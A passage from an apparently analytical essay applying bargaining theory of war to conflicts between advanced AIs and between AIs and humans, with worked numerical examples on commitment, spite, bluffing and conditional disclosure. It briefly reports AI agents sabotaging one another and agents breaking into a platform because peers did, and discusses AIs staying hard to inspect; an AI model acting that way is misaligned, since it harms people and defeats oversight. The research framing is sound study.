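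This does little to weaken the claim that the six categories cover every conflict between ideal agents. But the claim holds partly because miscoordination is such a broad category, covering almost any fight between rational parties who hoped for a deal and misjudged each other. Even if the list is complete, we can't infer from it how often each kind of conflict would occur.

### Why great capability may not bring peace

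Clifton accepts much of the optimists' case for inspection and mergers, and adds another tool, conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its secrets only to a rival already bound not to misuse them. Clifton cites a proof that an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents with this ability, but gives three reasons to doubt that AIs would have such abilities when they needed them.

One is time pressure early in AI development. Suppose A cannot show B how it works, but could build a more transparent successor if it took the time. In the 100-unit example, suppose the delay would reduce A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.4. The bargaining range for A's share would then fall from 50–70 units to 30–50. Even the best deal after the delay would give A no more than the 50 units it expects from fighting at once. If those were its only options, A would have no reason to make itself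 easier to trust. The two AIs could avoid the problem by pausing together, but only if they already trusted each other.

Another reason they might fight is that destructive abilities may arrive before cooperative ones. Early AIs might be able to start a ruinous war without being able to design a successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee conflicts in their own reasoning. They might then be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what could go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives some support for this order of events. When it was published, many of the results on how AIs could make credible commitments or become transparent to each other were still theoretical. The survey also warns that AI could become better at cyberattacks without defence improving as much, so that coercion would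 take fewer resources and perhaps be harder to detect. Attacks that took fewer resources would also narrow the bargaining range.

The last of Clifton's reasons, the limits of computation, would apply even to very advanced AIs. A civilisation of AIs might be so complex that no summary could capture how willing it is to fight. A rival would then have to simulate what that civilisation would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computation, and might still be unable to verify that it was simulating the right thing. This problem matters less when war would waste a lot of resources, because the two sides can then reach a deal with only rough knowledge of each other. In the 100-unit example, a deal is still possible as long as A's estimate of its own chance of winning is less than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of that chance.

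The first two reasons apply only for a limited period, so Dai could still be right about the long run. But that would matter little if a war during that period had already settled who controlled the resources.

*Multi-Agent Risks* adds that AIs clever enough to solve human problems of cooperation might create harder ones of their own. It compares them to adults, who can often stop children from fighting but still fight each other. Two AIs might, for example, make unbreakable commitments to incompatible demands, because each may have to choose its demand before it knows the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could worsen conflict in this way, though they also open new routes to cooperation. Clifton, drawing partly on the same group's modelling, notes that a small improvement in credibility could be harmful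 even if perfect credibility would help. Agents whose threats are more believable may make more threats and end up carrying more of them out.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) takes the point further by modeling two AIs that make only fully credible commitments and have no private information in Fearon's sense, which removes two of the standard explanations for war. Each AI commits in advance to a bargaining procedure without being certain which procedure the other will choose. If one procedure ends up insisting on 50% of the resource and the other on 70%, bargaining fails, and each AI carries out its plan for that case, which may be to fight. The AIs may have inaccurate beliefs about each other's commitments, so an equilibrium isn't guaranteed. The model doesn't determine how often bargaining would fail, and it leaves out reputation, which might make an AI more careful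 about its demands if it expects to bargain with others later.

AIs might reduce the danger by committing to a fallback procedure that takes over if their first demands clash. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, each used if the one before it fails. But the AIs would have to agree on the fallback too, or at least choose compatible ones.

### From wars with people to wars between AIs

The nearest published application of this theory is to war between humans and AIs. Goldstein (2025), inspired partly by an exchange between Dai and Matthew Barnett on LessWrong, argues that such a war is relatively likely. Goldstein considers AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Without a government of their own, these AIs might still pool money and form police forces, act through a very large AI company, or rebel inside an existing state.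 Goldstein does not discuss wars between AIs, so extending the argument to them is an inference, and some of the paper's causes of war apply better than others.

The first cause is disagreement about who would win. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. People and AIs have also never fought a war, and such a war might be fought over information and control of the internet, with untried weapons. AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in new settings. Most of this should also apply to a conflict between two AIs. They would have no past wars to learn from, and unless they could inspect each other, each would find the other's plans hard to predict. Either side might also bluff, and with so little evidence, the other would find the bluff harder to dismiss.

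Other sources of disagreement may be weaker between two AIs than between people and AIs. People and AIs may analyse evidence in different ways, make decisions at very different speeds and be vulnerable to different weapons. A biological weapon may do nothing to an AI. If two AIs ran on similar chips, each would know more about what could damage the other, and if developers had trained them in similar ways, they might draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident because many will refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and an AI is less likely to make that mistake about another AI.

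Similar AIs can still fail to agree. Suppose A and B are near copies that both overrate themselves, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. If fighting would use up 10 units of each one's resources, A will accept no less than 60 of the 100 units. B thinks A has only a 30% chance, so it will concede no more than 40. No deal is acceptable to both, even though they reason in the same way. They would need to agree on who would win, but their shared bias leads each to expect that it would.

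Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Goldstein adds that some abilities may appear suddenly, and that AIs may speed up their own improvement. People might therefore prefer to fight before the balance of power turns against them. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little time to adjust the terms of a bargain or find allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues similarly that a state nearing superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive attack by another state.

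When AI improves, people become weaker by comparison, but two AIs that improve at the same pace need not gain or lose ground against each other. The danger between them comes from uneven growth, such as a breakthrough that one AI makes and the other cannot copy. Each might then fear being the one left behind. Compute makes this worse, because an AI that gains a larger share in a settlement can use it to become stronger.

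The third cause explains why a war might escalate. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that enemies limit their wars using focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

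Focal points often depend on symmetry, because each side needs to be able to retaliate in kind. People have cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, and their data centres may even stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. Two AIs would be more symmetrical, since both would have data centres, power supplies and perhaps copies of themselves. A rule such as "no attacks on power stations" could therefore protect both, though they would still lack the precedents and conventions that help states predict where an enemy will stop.

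Goldstein briefly mentions other causes of war. Fast decisions lead to errors, which seems at least as true when both sides are machines. Political leaders might start a war against AIs to distract voters from economic trouble, but that has no clear counterpart between AIs. To lower the risk of war, Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting their growth, increasing trade between people and AIs, and perhaps giving AIs a territory with a clear border, such as Antarctica.

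Goldstein suggests that developers build AIs with many different architectures, so that the AIs would find it hard to act together against people. But this variety could also put people at risk by making wars between the AIs more likely. AIs that think in very different ways might find it hard to agree on who would win a war, or to recognise the same stopping places once one had begun.

A reader of Goldstein's summary on LessWrong objected that the argument assumes an AI that can be negotiated with. The reader had pictured an AI catastrophe as more like a hurricane or an asteroid, and thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would do little to help the ants. Goldstein partly agrees, since the paper sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. The same difficulty would arise between two AIs only if one were far stronger than the other.

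## The view that the bargaining model does not fit AIs

The reader who compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane was questioning the bargaining model itself rather than one of its predictions. Optimists and pessimists about peace among AIs mostly share this model, in which each party has one set of goals, wants more for itself, and chooses whatever has the best expected result. If real AIs are not like this, knowing that a bargaining range exists may help little in predicting whether they would fight.

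### One party or many

Fearon left leaders who benefit from wars while others suffer the losses out of his analysis, but considered them very important in practice. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) adds such leaders to Fearon's three causes as a separate kind of bargaining failure. A LessWrong commenter in 2017 had the same worry about superintelligences.

Suppose A is made up of many copies of one model, and the copies that guard its data centres decide whether to fight B. The guards hold half of whatever A has, and the other copies bear all of A's costs of fighting. A expects to win 60 of the 100 units in a war, so the guards expect 30. They prefer any settlement that gives A more than 60, and B will concede up to 70, so a deal is still possible, although the guards demand more than they would if they shared the costs.

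The guards do better from war than from a settlement if they keep a larger share of what A wins by force than of what it gets by treaty. Suppose they would keep three quarters of the spoils, and so expect 45 units from a war, but only half of any settlement. A settlement would then have to give A at least 90 units to match what they expect from war, and B will concede at most 70.

Whether copies would have such separate interests depends on what they want. If they all want as many paperclips as possible, it doesn't matter to them which copy holds the compute, and A behaves as one party. If training has taught each copy to care about its own task, the guards may welcome a war in which the copies doing research lose most of their chips. Copies of the same model do not necessarily share a purpose. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson 2026) describes an experiment by the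 AI developer Anthropic in which copies of its Claude model with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another.

Copies can also act together without deciding anything as a group. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. But a group that drifts into an attack like this never makes the comparison between war and a deal that the bargaining model assumes.

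Even a group that does compare them may be unable to settle on an answer. Suppose A consists of three groups of copies, any two of which can approve a treaty, and B offers A 60 units. The groups could take 20 each, but two of them would do better to take 30 each and leave the third with nothing. The third could then offer one of them 35 and keep 25. Whatever the division, two groups can always gain by agreeing on a different one, so B cannot tell which treaty A would honour. Jackson and Morelli see this kind of inconsistency in states with many factions, even when each faction is rational.

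The best reply is that the parts of an AI can bargain with one another too. In the example where the guards keep three quarters of the spoils, the other copies expect to gain 15 units from a war but lose 10 in the fighting, which leaves them with 5. If A instead settles for 60 units and gives the guards 46, the others keep 14, and both groups do better than in a war. To explain the war, we then have to ask why the parts of A could not make this deal. Many political scientists treat human wars in the same way, according to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025). When a war looks irrational for a state, they keep the bargaining framework and look for the separate incentives of the state's leaders.

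### When one side is far stronger

A accepts a settlement only if its share is at least p − a, its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. The most that B can keep is therefore

1 − (p − a) = (1 − p) + a,

which is B's chance of winning plus the cost that a war would impose on A. Both terms shrink as A gets stronger.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of fighting | Most B can keep, out of 100 units |
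|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A bargain exists in every row, but B may get less than this. If B would lose 10 units in a war, its expected payoff from fighting is zero or negative in the last three rows, so A could demand everything.

The objection is that a bargaining model is of little use here because the stronger AI hardly needs a bargain. In the third row, A gains at most 2 units by settling. If A would lose 3 units by negotiating the deal and policing it afterwards, it does better to fight. B would lose far more from the war than A would, but B can't compensate A for negotiating because A is already getting nearly everything.

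Lake and Wan give the standard answer that power affects who gets more from a settlement but not the probability of war. If one side is clearly going to win, the other can surrender at the start and spare both the losses of a fight. That is a good reason to doubt that very unequal AIs would fight long wars. But surrendering would be almost as bad for the weaker AI's goals as being defeated.

Risk aversion does not help the weaker side much either. According to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a misaligned AI that dislikes risk would cooperate with people, roughly, if it thought it was more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI that is almost certain to win would not meet this condition.

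The same reasoning applies between two AIs. Suppose they dispute 100 units of a resource, war costs nothing, and A values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to it as the whole. With a 60% chance of winning everything, A would accept a sure 36 units instead of fighting, whereas it would require 60 if it were indifferent to risk. With a 99% chance, it would require about 98.

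### An AI that wants its rival to have less

So far A has cared about its own holdings and not about B's. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Their definition covers vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups as well as a general wish to do harm. Clifton counts spite among the conflict-prone preferences, along with a taste for risk and "unforgivingness", the disposition to keep punishing a rival indefinitely unless one gets one's favourite settlement.

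To see what spite does to the bargaining range, let each party value an outcome at its own holdings minus s times the other's. After a war A expects to hold 50 units and B expects to hold 30, so war is worth 50 − 30s to A. A settlement that gives A x units is worth x − s(100 − x) to A. Comparing the two, A prefers to settle if

x > (50 + 70s) / (1 + s),

and the same steps for B give

x < (70 + 50s) / (1 + s).

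| s | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B concedes to A | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

At s = 1, each party cares only about its lead over the other. War leaves A 20 units ahead on average, and so does a 60–40 split. Neither gains by avoiding the war, because each values the other's loss of 10 units as much as it minds its own. Above s = 1, no division is acceptable to both.

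Spite is much less dangerous when only one side has it. If only A is spiteful, the least it will accept rises towards 70 as s grows but never reaches it, because a settlement at 70 already leaves B with no more than B expects to have after a war. In general, a range exists as long as the two parties' values of s multiply to less than 1. This does not cover a party that enjoys the fighting itself, because no settlement can give it that enjoyment.

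Even moderate spite makes it easier for other problems to prevent a deal. At s = 0.5 on both sides, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its own chance of winning is less than about 7 percentage points above B's estimate of A's chance. Without spite, the limit is 20 points.

Training could make an AI spiteful, even though a paperclip maximiser has no reason to care how many pencils its rival makes, except as a use of resources. Suppose an agent has 10 points and its opponent has 12. The agent can either earn one more point or give up one point to destroy four of the opponent's. Training that rewards the agent's own score favours earning the point, which gives it 11 instead of 9. But the agent would still trail its opponent's 12, so training that rewards finishing ahead favours the attack, after which the agent wins by 9 to 8.

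An agent could learn to attack in such cases purely as a means of winning. Macé and colleagues worry that it might instead come to value the opponent's losses for their own sake, much as the agent that learned to open chests came to value keys. An agent that fully internalised the goal of maximising its own score minus its opponent's would have s = 1, which reduces the bargaining range to a single point.

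Macé and colleagues describe three other routes to spite. A reputation for spite can make others give way, so training might select for spite as a kind of commitment. An AI might copy people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them. Or it might extend a useful habit of punishment too far. If the threat of endless punishment keeps every agent in a training environment cooperative, no agent ever carries out the threat, and training never corrects its severity.

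Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring agents on absolute performance, removing zero-sum games from training, and filtering spiteful examples out of training data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work in a misaligned AI, because nobody yet knows how habits formed early in training shape an AI's final goals.

Researchers have begun to look for such preferences in language models. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested whether models show something like envy when they compete with other models. Some chose the highest payoff for themselves, while others chose an advantage over their rivals. The results varied with context and opponent.

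The experiment in *Outraged AI* (2025) comes closer to vengefulness. A model watches one player divide 30 points with another, and can then give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to cut the divider's earnings to zero. In the terms used above, if a model gives up 9 points to destroy 27, it values each point the divider loses at least a third as much as a point it gains. The study found that language models gave more weight to emotion than to the points they would give up when they enforced fairness. Spite triggered by unfairness would worsen a conflict with a rival that the AI considered unfair, but it might also discourage unfair demands.

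A preference that appears in a game may not guide what a model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between language models' preferences and their behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents, either for an ordinary competition or for one with harmful consequences. The harmful version won only 40.5% of the quality comparisons, where chance would give 50%, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. If the models had a general taste for harm, their work should have been better in the harmful version, not worse. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and the prospect of harming a competitor might not lower the quality of their work in the same way.

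Clifton thinks that AIs that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely, and that milder spite aggravates the other causes of war. Consistent with this, the bargaining model still yields a range of deals when spite is included, up to a definite limit. The model does not help when one party wants the other eliminated, and Jackson and Morelli note that even perfectly enforceable agreements may not appease such a party.

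### Agents that do not calculate as the model requires

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a fixed value, weights each value by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The bargaining range depends on each side behaving roughly this way. If A accepts 55 units when B presents them as a gain from nothing, but refuses the same 55 when B presents them as a cut from 60, then A has no fixed minimum, and B cannot rely on A to prefer a division in the mid-fifties to war.

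One reply is to define rationality broadly. Jackson and Morelli, like Clifton, judge an agent's choices by its own aims and beliefs. The beliefs may be false and the aims need not be material, so the theory covers many wars of religion and ideology. Jackson and Morelli also recognize the danger that we can then call any act rational by supposing that the agent liked the result. To make the theory testable for an AI, we would have to measure the AI's preferences in one setting and show that they predict its choices in another. The gap that *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports suggests this will not be easy with language models.

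Another reply is that the model can accommodate flawed reasoning. Lake and Wan point to work on "bounded rationality" that builds imperfect decision-making into models of war. Mohseni defines preferences as a summary of what AIs reliably do, which also doesn't require them to calculate perfectly. Both replies work only if the AI behaves regularly enough for a rival to learn what it will accept.

Rational agents need not be in equilibrium either, as the clash between demands for 65 and 45 units showed. An AI that reasons perfectly may also doubt that its rival does. Suppose peace is worth 60 units to A, striking first is worth 50, and suffering the first strike is worth 30. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will attack regardless of what A does, waiting is worth 60 − 30q, so A does better to strike first once q exceeds one third. A may therefore attack even if B is fully rational,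 and if B can foresee A's fear, B has a reason to strike first. Jackson and Morelli count such wars as rational, since each party does the best it can given its doubts about the other.

### Criticisms from the study of human wars

Some political scientists also doubt that the theory explains wars between states. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts most of Fearon's reasoning but argues that we cannot use it to predict which crises will become wars. In his example, two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A $20, but only B knows its own cost. A bases its demand on the cost it expects B to have, and war follows if B's true cost is low enough for B to refuse. If A had known anything that predicted the refusal, it would have asked for less. Whether war occurs therefore depends on factors that neither A nor an observer who knows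 no more than A could foresee.

Gartzke compares the theory to poker, where players bet only because the cards are hidden. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, later reported a mistake in Gartzke's proof. Correcting it seems to make large samples of wars less useful for testing rational explanations than Gartzke had thought. If the main argument survives, the model could still identify conditions that make war between AIs more likely, but it could not predict whether two particular AIs would fight.

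Gartzke also asks why wars stop. If A attacks because B cannot promise restraint, or because A loves risk, fighting alone changes neither fact, and the war should go on until one side can no longer fight. Gartzke infers that commitment problems cause few wars between states, which is nearly the opposite of Powell's judgement. The inference is weaker for AIs, because a war in which the winner deletes every copy of the loser would end the commitment problem permanently.

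Another objection is to Fearon's claim that rational agents with identical information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so that any disagreement must come from private information. Kirshner (2023) calls this implausible in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, repeating a criticism first made in 2000. Experts who study the same evidence often disagree because they have different theories of how the world works. Nobody knows the odds in a war the way we know the odds of rolling a five with two dice. *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) traces Fearon's assumption to a school of macroeconomics and argues that the global financial crisis exposed that school's limits.

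If Kirshner is right, two AIs could share all their secrets and still disagree too much about their odds of winning to reach a deal. The criticism is strongest for AIs that learned from different data or reason in different ways, and weakest for copies of one model. Much of the bargaining model still applies, because smaller disagreements leave room for a deal. Political scientists have argued over whether rational parties could fight merely because both are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar argue that they could, and reject a rival class of models as unsuited to studying crisis bargaining.

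Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, tests the theory against the Iraq War of 2003. Lake grants that it draws attention to a real commitment problem, but finds it inadequate as an explanation of the war. In Lake's account, Washington and Baghdad were ignorant largely because each deceived itself. The theory also leaves out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after conquering it. Suppose A would have to spend 15 units to run what it won from B. With a 60% chance of winning, that lowers the value of war to A by 9 units, from 50 to 41. If A overlooks the expense, it will refuse offers between 41 and 50 that it ought to accept. Lake concludes that the study of war needs a new behavioural theory, based on how decision-makers actually think.

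Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that no such revolution is necessary. They argue that the United States feared Iraq would secretly acquire nuclear weapons, and could not be sure of detecting the attempt in time. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less willing to take that risk. The same reasoning explains why they did not invade North Korea, which had a real nuclear programme but could have done great damage with conventional weapons. Lake answers that a rational model that predicts a war may still be the wrong model.

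A behavioural theory for AIs would have to start from the mistakes they make, some of which may come from people. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, and that an AI trained on examples of human negotiation could therefore learn to act spitefully.

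## Hidden strength and the incentive to bluff

Two AIs that reason without mistakes can still fight if one knows something about its own strength that the other does not. The less informed AI may demand more than a strong rival would concede, because the rival might be weak.

### Risk and return

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of compute, and fighting would use up 10 units from each of them. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would win a war with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. A weak B therefore expects 30 − 10 = 20 units from war, and a strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60. A makes a single demand, and B fights if it expects more from war than from accepting, and accepts otherwise.

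If A demands 40 units, B keeps 60 and accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 80, B keeps 20, which only a weak B will accept. A strong B fights, and A then expects 30 − 10 = 20 units. Demanding an amount between 40 and 80 carries the same risk of a fight as demanding 80, but A gains less if B accepts.

| A's demand | A's result if B is weak | A's result if B is strong | Average at even odds |
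|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 (deal) | 40 (deal) | 40 |
| 80 | 80 (deal) | 20 (war) | 50 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being weak. If A demands 80, it expects to get 80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q, which is more than the safe 40 when q is above one third. If q is one half, A therefore demands 80, and war follows half the time. Each war leaves the two of them with 20 fewer units in total. In this example A bears the whole loss, because a strong B gets 60 either way, while A gets 20 instead of the 40 it would have had if it had known that B was strong.

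A can face the same gamble without any doubt about strength, as in Gartzke's example, where only B knows its own cost of fighting.

### Why words do not help

A learns nothing from B's statements about its own strength, because a weak B would say the same thing as a strong one. If A believed these statements, a weak B could keep 60 units instead of 20 by claiming to be strong. Fearon proves more generally that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A does not pick its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing.

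True warnings can fail because the other side may take them for bluffs. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

A signal carries more information if a weak party would not want to send it. Suppose that once A is convinced of B's strength, the two share equally the 20 units they save by not fighting. A strong B then keeps 70 units and a weak B keeps 30. A weak B gains 40 by passing for strong, while a strong B gains only 10 over war by proving its strength. B therefore cannot prove its strength just by burning resources, because a display large enough to deter a weak B would use up more than a strong B gains from it.

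Running a risk of war is a better signal, since a weak B has more to lose from a war. Suppose the signal itself starts a war with probability r. A weak B that bluffs gets 70(1 − r) + 20r = 70 − 50r. It gets 30 if it is honest, so bluffing is the better choice until r reaches 0.8. To send a signal that a weak B wouldn't copy, a strong B would therefore have to run an 80% risk of the war it was trying to avoid. Fearon notes that costly signals, such as mobilising troops, do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may raise it.

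Fighting one opponent can also be a signal to others. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a war it will lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. An AI with several rivals could have the same reason to refuse a deal it would accept if it had only one rival.

### What a better procedure could do

A and B could exchange offers or ask a mediator to propose a division, instead of bargaining through a single demand. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask what any procedure could achieve if each party remains free to reject a settlement and fight. They use the revelation principle: any equilibrium outcome of a complicated procedure is also an equilibrium outcome of a simple one in which the parties report their private information and have no reason to lie. To show that no procedure can guarantee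 peace, it is therefore enough to show that no simple procedure of this kind can.

The same reasoning applies to the 100-unit example. A strong B needs at least 60 units. If peace is certain, a weak B must get 60 too, or it would claim to be strong. That leaves A with at most 40. A expects 60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q from fighting, which is more than 40 when q is above one half. When q is one half or less, a mediator who proposed 40 units for A and 60 for B could keep the peace, even though A would often have risked war if it had made the demand itself. When q is above one half, no procedure can guarantee peace. At q = 0.8, for example, A needs 52 units and a strong B needs 60, but only 100 are available. Fey and Ramsay show that an outsider can sometimes cover such a shortfall with a subsidy, which here would be 12 units.

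More destructive wars make this easier. If each side lost 20 units by fighting, whoever won, a strong B would accept 50 and A could never expect more than 50 from war, so both would always accept an even split. In this example, a safe division exists whatever A believes if their combined losses from fighting are at least as large as the 40-point gap between A's best and worst odds.

Fey and Ramsay find that doubt about a rival's costs is much less harmful than doubt about its strength. If both parties know that A would win with probability 0.6, a 60–40 split is better than war for both, whatever each one's costs of fighting are. But Goldstein's points about measuring AI strength suggest that two AIs would be unsure of each other's strength.

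### Proof, and why silence gives a party away

AIs might be able to prove their strength by letting a rival inspect their code and records. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied what happens when a party can reveal private information in a form that others can check. Under a range of conditions, the option to prove private information is enough to make parties reveal all of it, a result economists call unraveling.

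Suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%, and the parties still share the savings from peace equally. If A knows B's strength, B keeps 30, 50 or 70 units, respectively. If B offers no proof of its strength in any of the three cases, A treats B as average and offers 50 units.

1. A B with a 70% chance does better to prove it and keep 70.
2. Silence now means that B's chance is 30% or 50%, so A offers a silent B only 40. A B with a 50% chance therefore proves its strength too.
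3. Only the weakest B has any reason to stay silent, so its silence tells A how strong it is.

The argument can fail in several ways. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions two that earlier economists identified. If A is not sure that B can prove how strong it is, a weak B can pretend that it can't. Proving strength may also use up too many resources. In the example with only weak and strong types, a strong B would give up no more than 10 units to prove its strength, because it can expect 60 from a war and would keep 70 after proving itself.

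Unraveling also requires that a strong party gain from proving its strength. When A makes a single demand, a strong B gets 60 units whether it proves its strength or fights. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the informed party does not prefer to be fully known, and finds that being able to show evidence leaves it worse off in some equilibria. Suppose q is one quarter. If B cannot prove its strength, A makes the safe demand and B always keeps 60. If B can prove its strength and every strong B does, A infers that a B that offers no proof is weak and takes 80 units from it. B's share, averaged over its possible strengths, drops from 60 to 50. An AI that expects to bargain with a more powerful negotiator may therefore have reason to remain hard to inspect.

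### Secrets that lose their value once shown

Some ways of proving strength weaken the side that uses them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. In Fearon's account, Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

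Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes modern weapons with the same problem. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. In the 1960s the United States kept secret its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States took years to recover even part of that ability. According to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, a public demonstration can make a cyber threat less credible, a drawback that missile tests don't have.

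AIs that expected to fight largely through software would often face this difficulty. Suppose a strong B differs from a weak B only in having found five flaws in A's software, each of which adds 8 percentage points to its chance of winning a war. If B reveals all five, A repairs them and B's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%. If B reveals none, A may think B is weak and demand 80 units.

Another War on the Rocks article suggests getting round this by "burning" one flaw, which means describing it privately to the rival. The rival can then be fairly sure that the flaws still in reserve are at least as damaging. Burning one flaw cuts B's chance of winning to 62%. If A believes B has four more, B keeps 62 units under equal sharing, slightly more than the 60 it could expect from a war with all its secrets intact. But if B had found only one flaw, and would otherwise keep 38 units, it could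 burn that flaw and pretend to have four more.

A party can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that they were effective while feeding it false technical information. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when the rival may struggle to find a countermeasure. If an AI could repair its own code within hours, its rivals would have little reason to reveal that they could attack that code.

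Secretly compromising a rival's defences is dangerous because the rival still bargains as if they worked. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that cyber operations against nuclear weapons or their command systems can undermine deterrence in a crisis and make war more likely.

### Disclosure only to a rival that is already bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton look for a way to share dangerous secrets safely. They begin with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. In it, a country is either weak or strong, and it also has a vulnerability in one of two places. If it lets a rival's inspectors measure its strength, they will also find the vulnerability.

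In the 100-unit dispute, suppose B's weak point is in one of two data centres. If A attacks the right one, A gains 10 units and B loses 25. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 15. A would lose 2.5 units on average by guessing, so it attacks neither. If a strong B admits A's inspectors, they find the weak point as well as confirming B's strength. B then gets a settlement of 70 units but loses 25 when A attacks, which leaves it with 45. B therefore prefers to refuse inspection and fight, which gives it 60 on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that war with a strong country can be the only equilibrium outcome if its rival thinks strength is unlikely enough, even though the country could prove everything about itself.

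Their solution is the conditional disclosure that Clifton hopes AIs could use. Each party chooses a "device", a binding rule that decides what the party does and which parties it shares its private information with, depending on the others' devices.

1. If the other party has chosen the agreed device, disclose everything to it and carry out the agreed action.
2. If it has chosen any other device, disclose nothing to it and impose the harshest available punishment.

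B's device might open its records to A if A has bound itself to leave the data centres alone and to give B a share that matches B's strength. Otherwise, B keeps the records closed and fights.

Under the theorem, an outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and "interim individually rational". An outcome is feasible if the parties could bring it about through a joint plan, which may include a shared lottery. It is interim individually rational if each party, knowing its own private information but not the other's, expects at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to leave it with as little as possible. Some of these outcomes waste nothing. For example, a strong B could get 70 units and a weak B 30, with no war and no attack on the data centres.

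An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges assumed that the parties could make conditional commitments but could not prove their strength. It therefore covered only agreements under which nobody would gain by lying. It excluded this agreement because a weak B would claim to be strong. When B's strength can be proved, B cannot lie about it, so the restriction is no longer needed.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the parties hold the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is before they learn their own private information. It also assumes that they can prove exactly what they know and cannot fake the proof, that each party's device responds correctly to the other's, and that both trust the same source of randomness. These are strong assumptions too. Kirshner observes that experts often disagree about the same evidence, which casts doubt on the shared beliefs. The theorem also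 does not determine which of its many equilibria the parties would reach, and they might choose devices that do not match.

Exact matching makes these devices fragile, because each would punish a rival whose device did the same thing but had different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that responds to behaviour. It simulates the other program, checks whether that program would disclose and cooperate, and does the same in return. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

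u × (1 / (1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff available in the game. If u is 100 units and ε is 1%, that comes to about 2 units.

The AIs would also need to read each other's programs without learning each other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI place a copy of itself in a sealed digital box. The copies inspect each other fully but can report only the agreed information. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

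### Simulating the war

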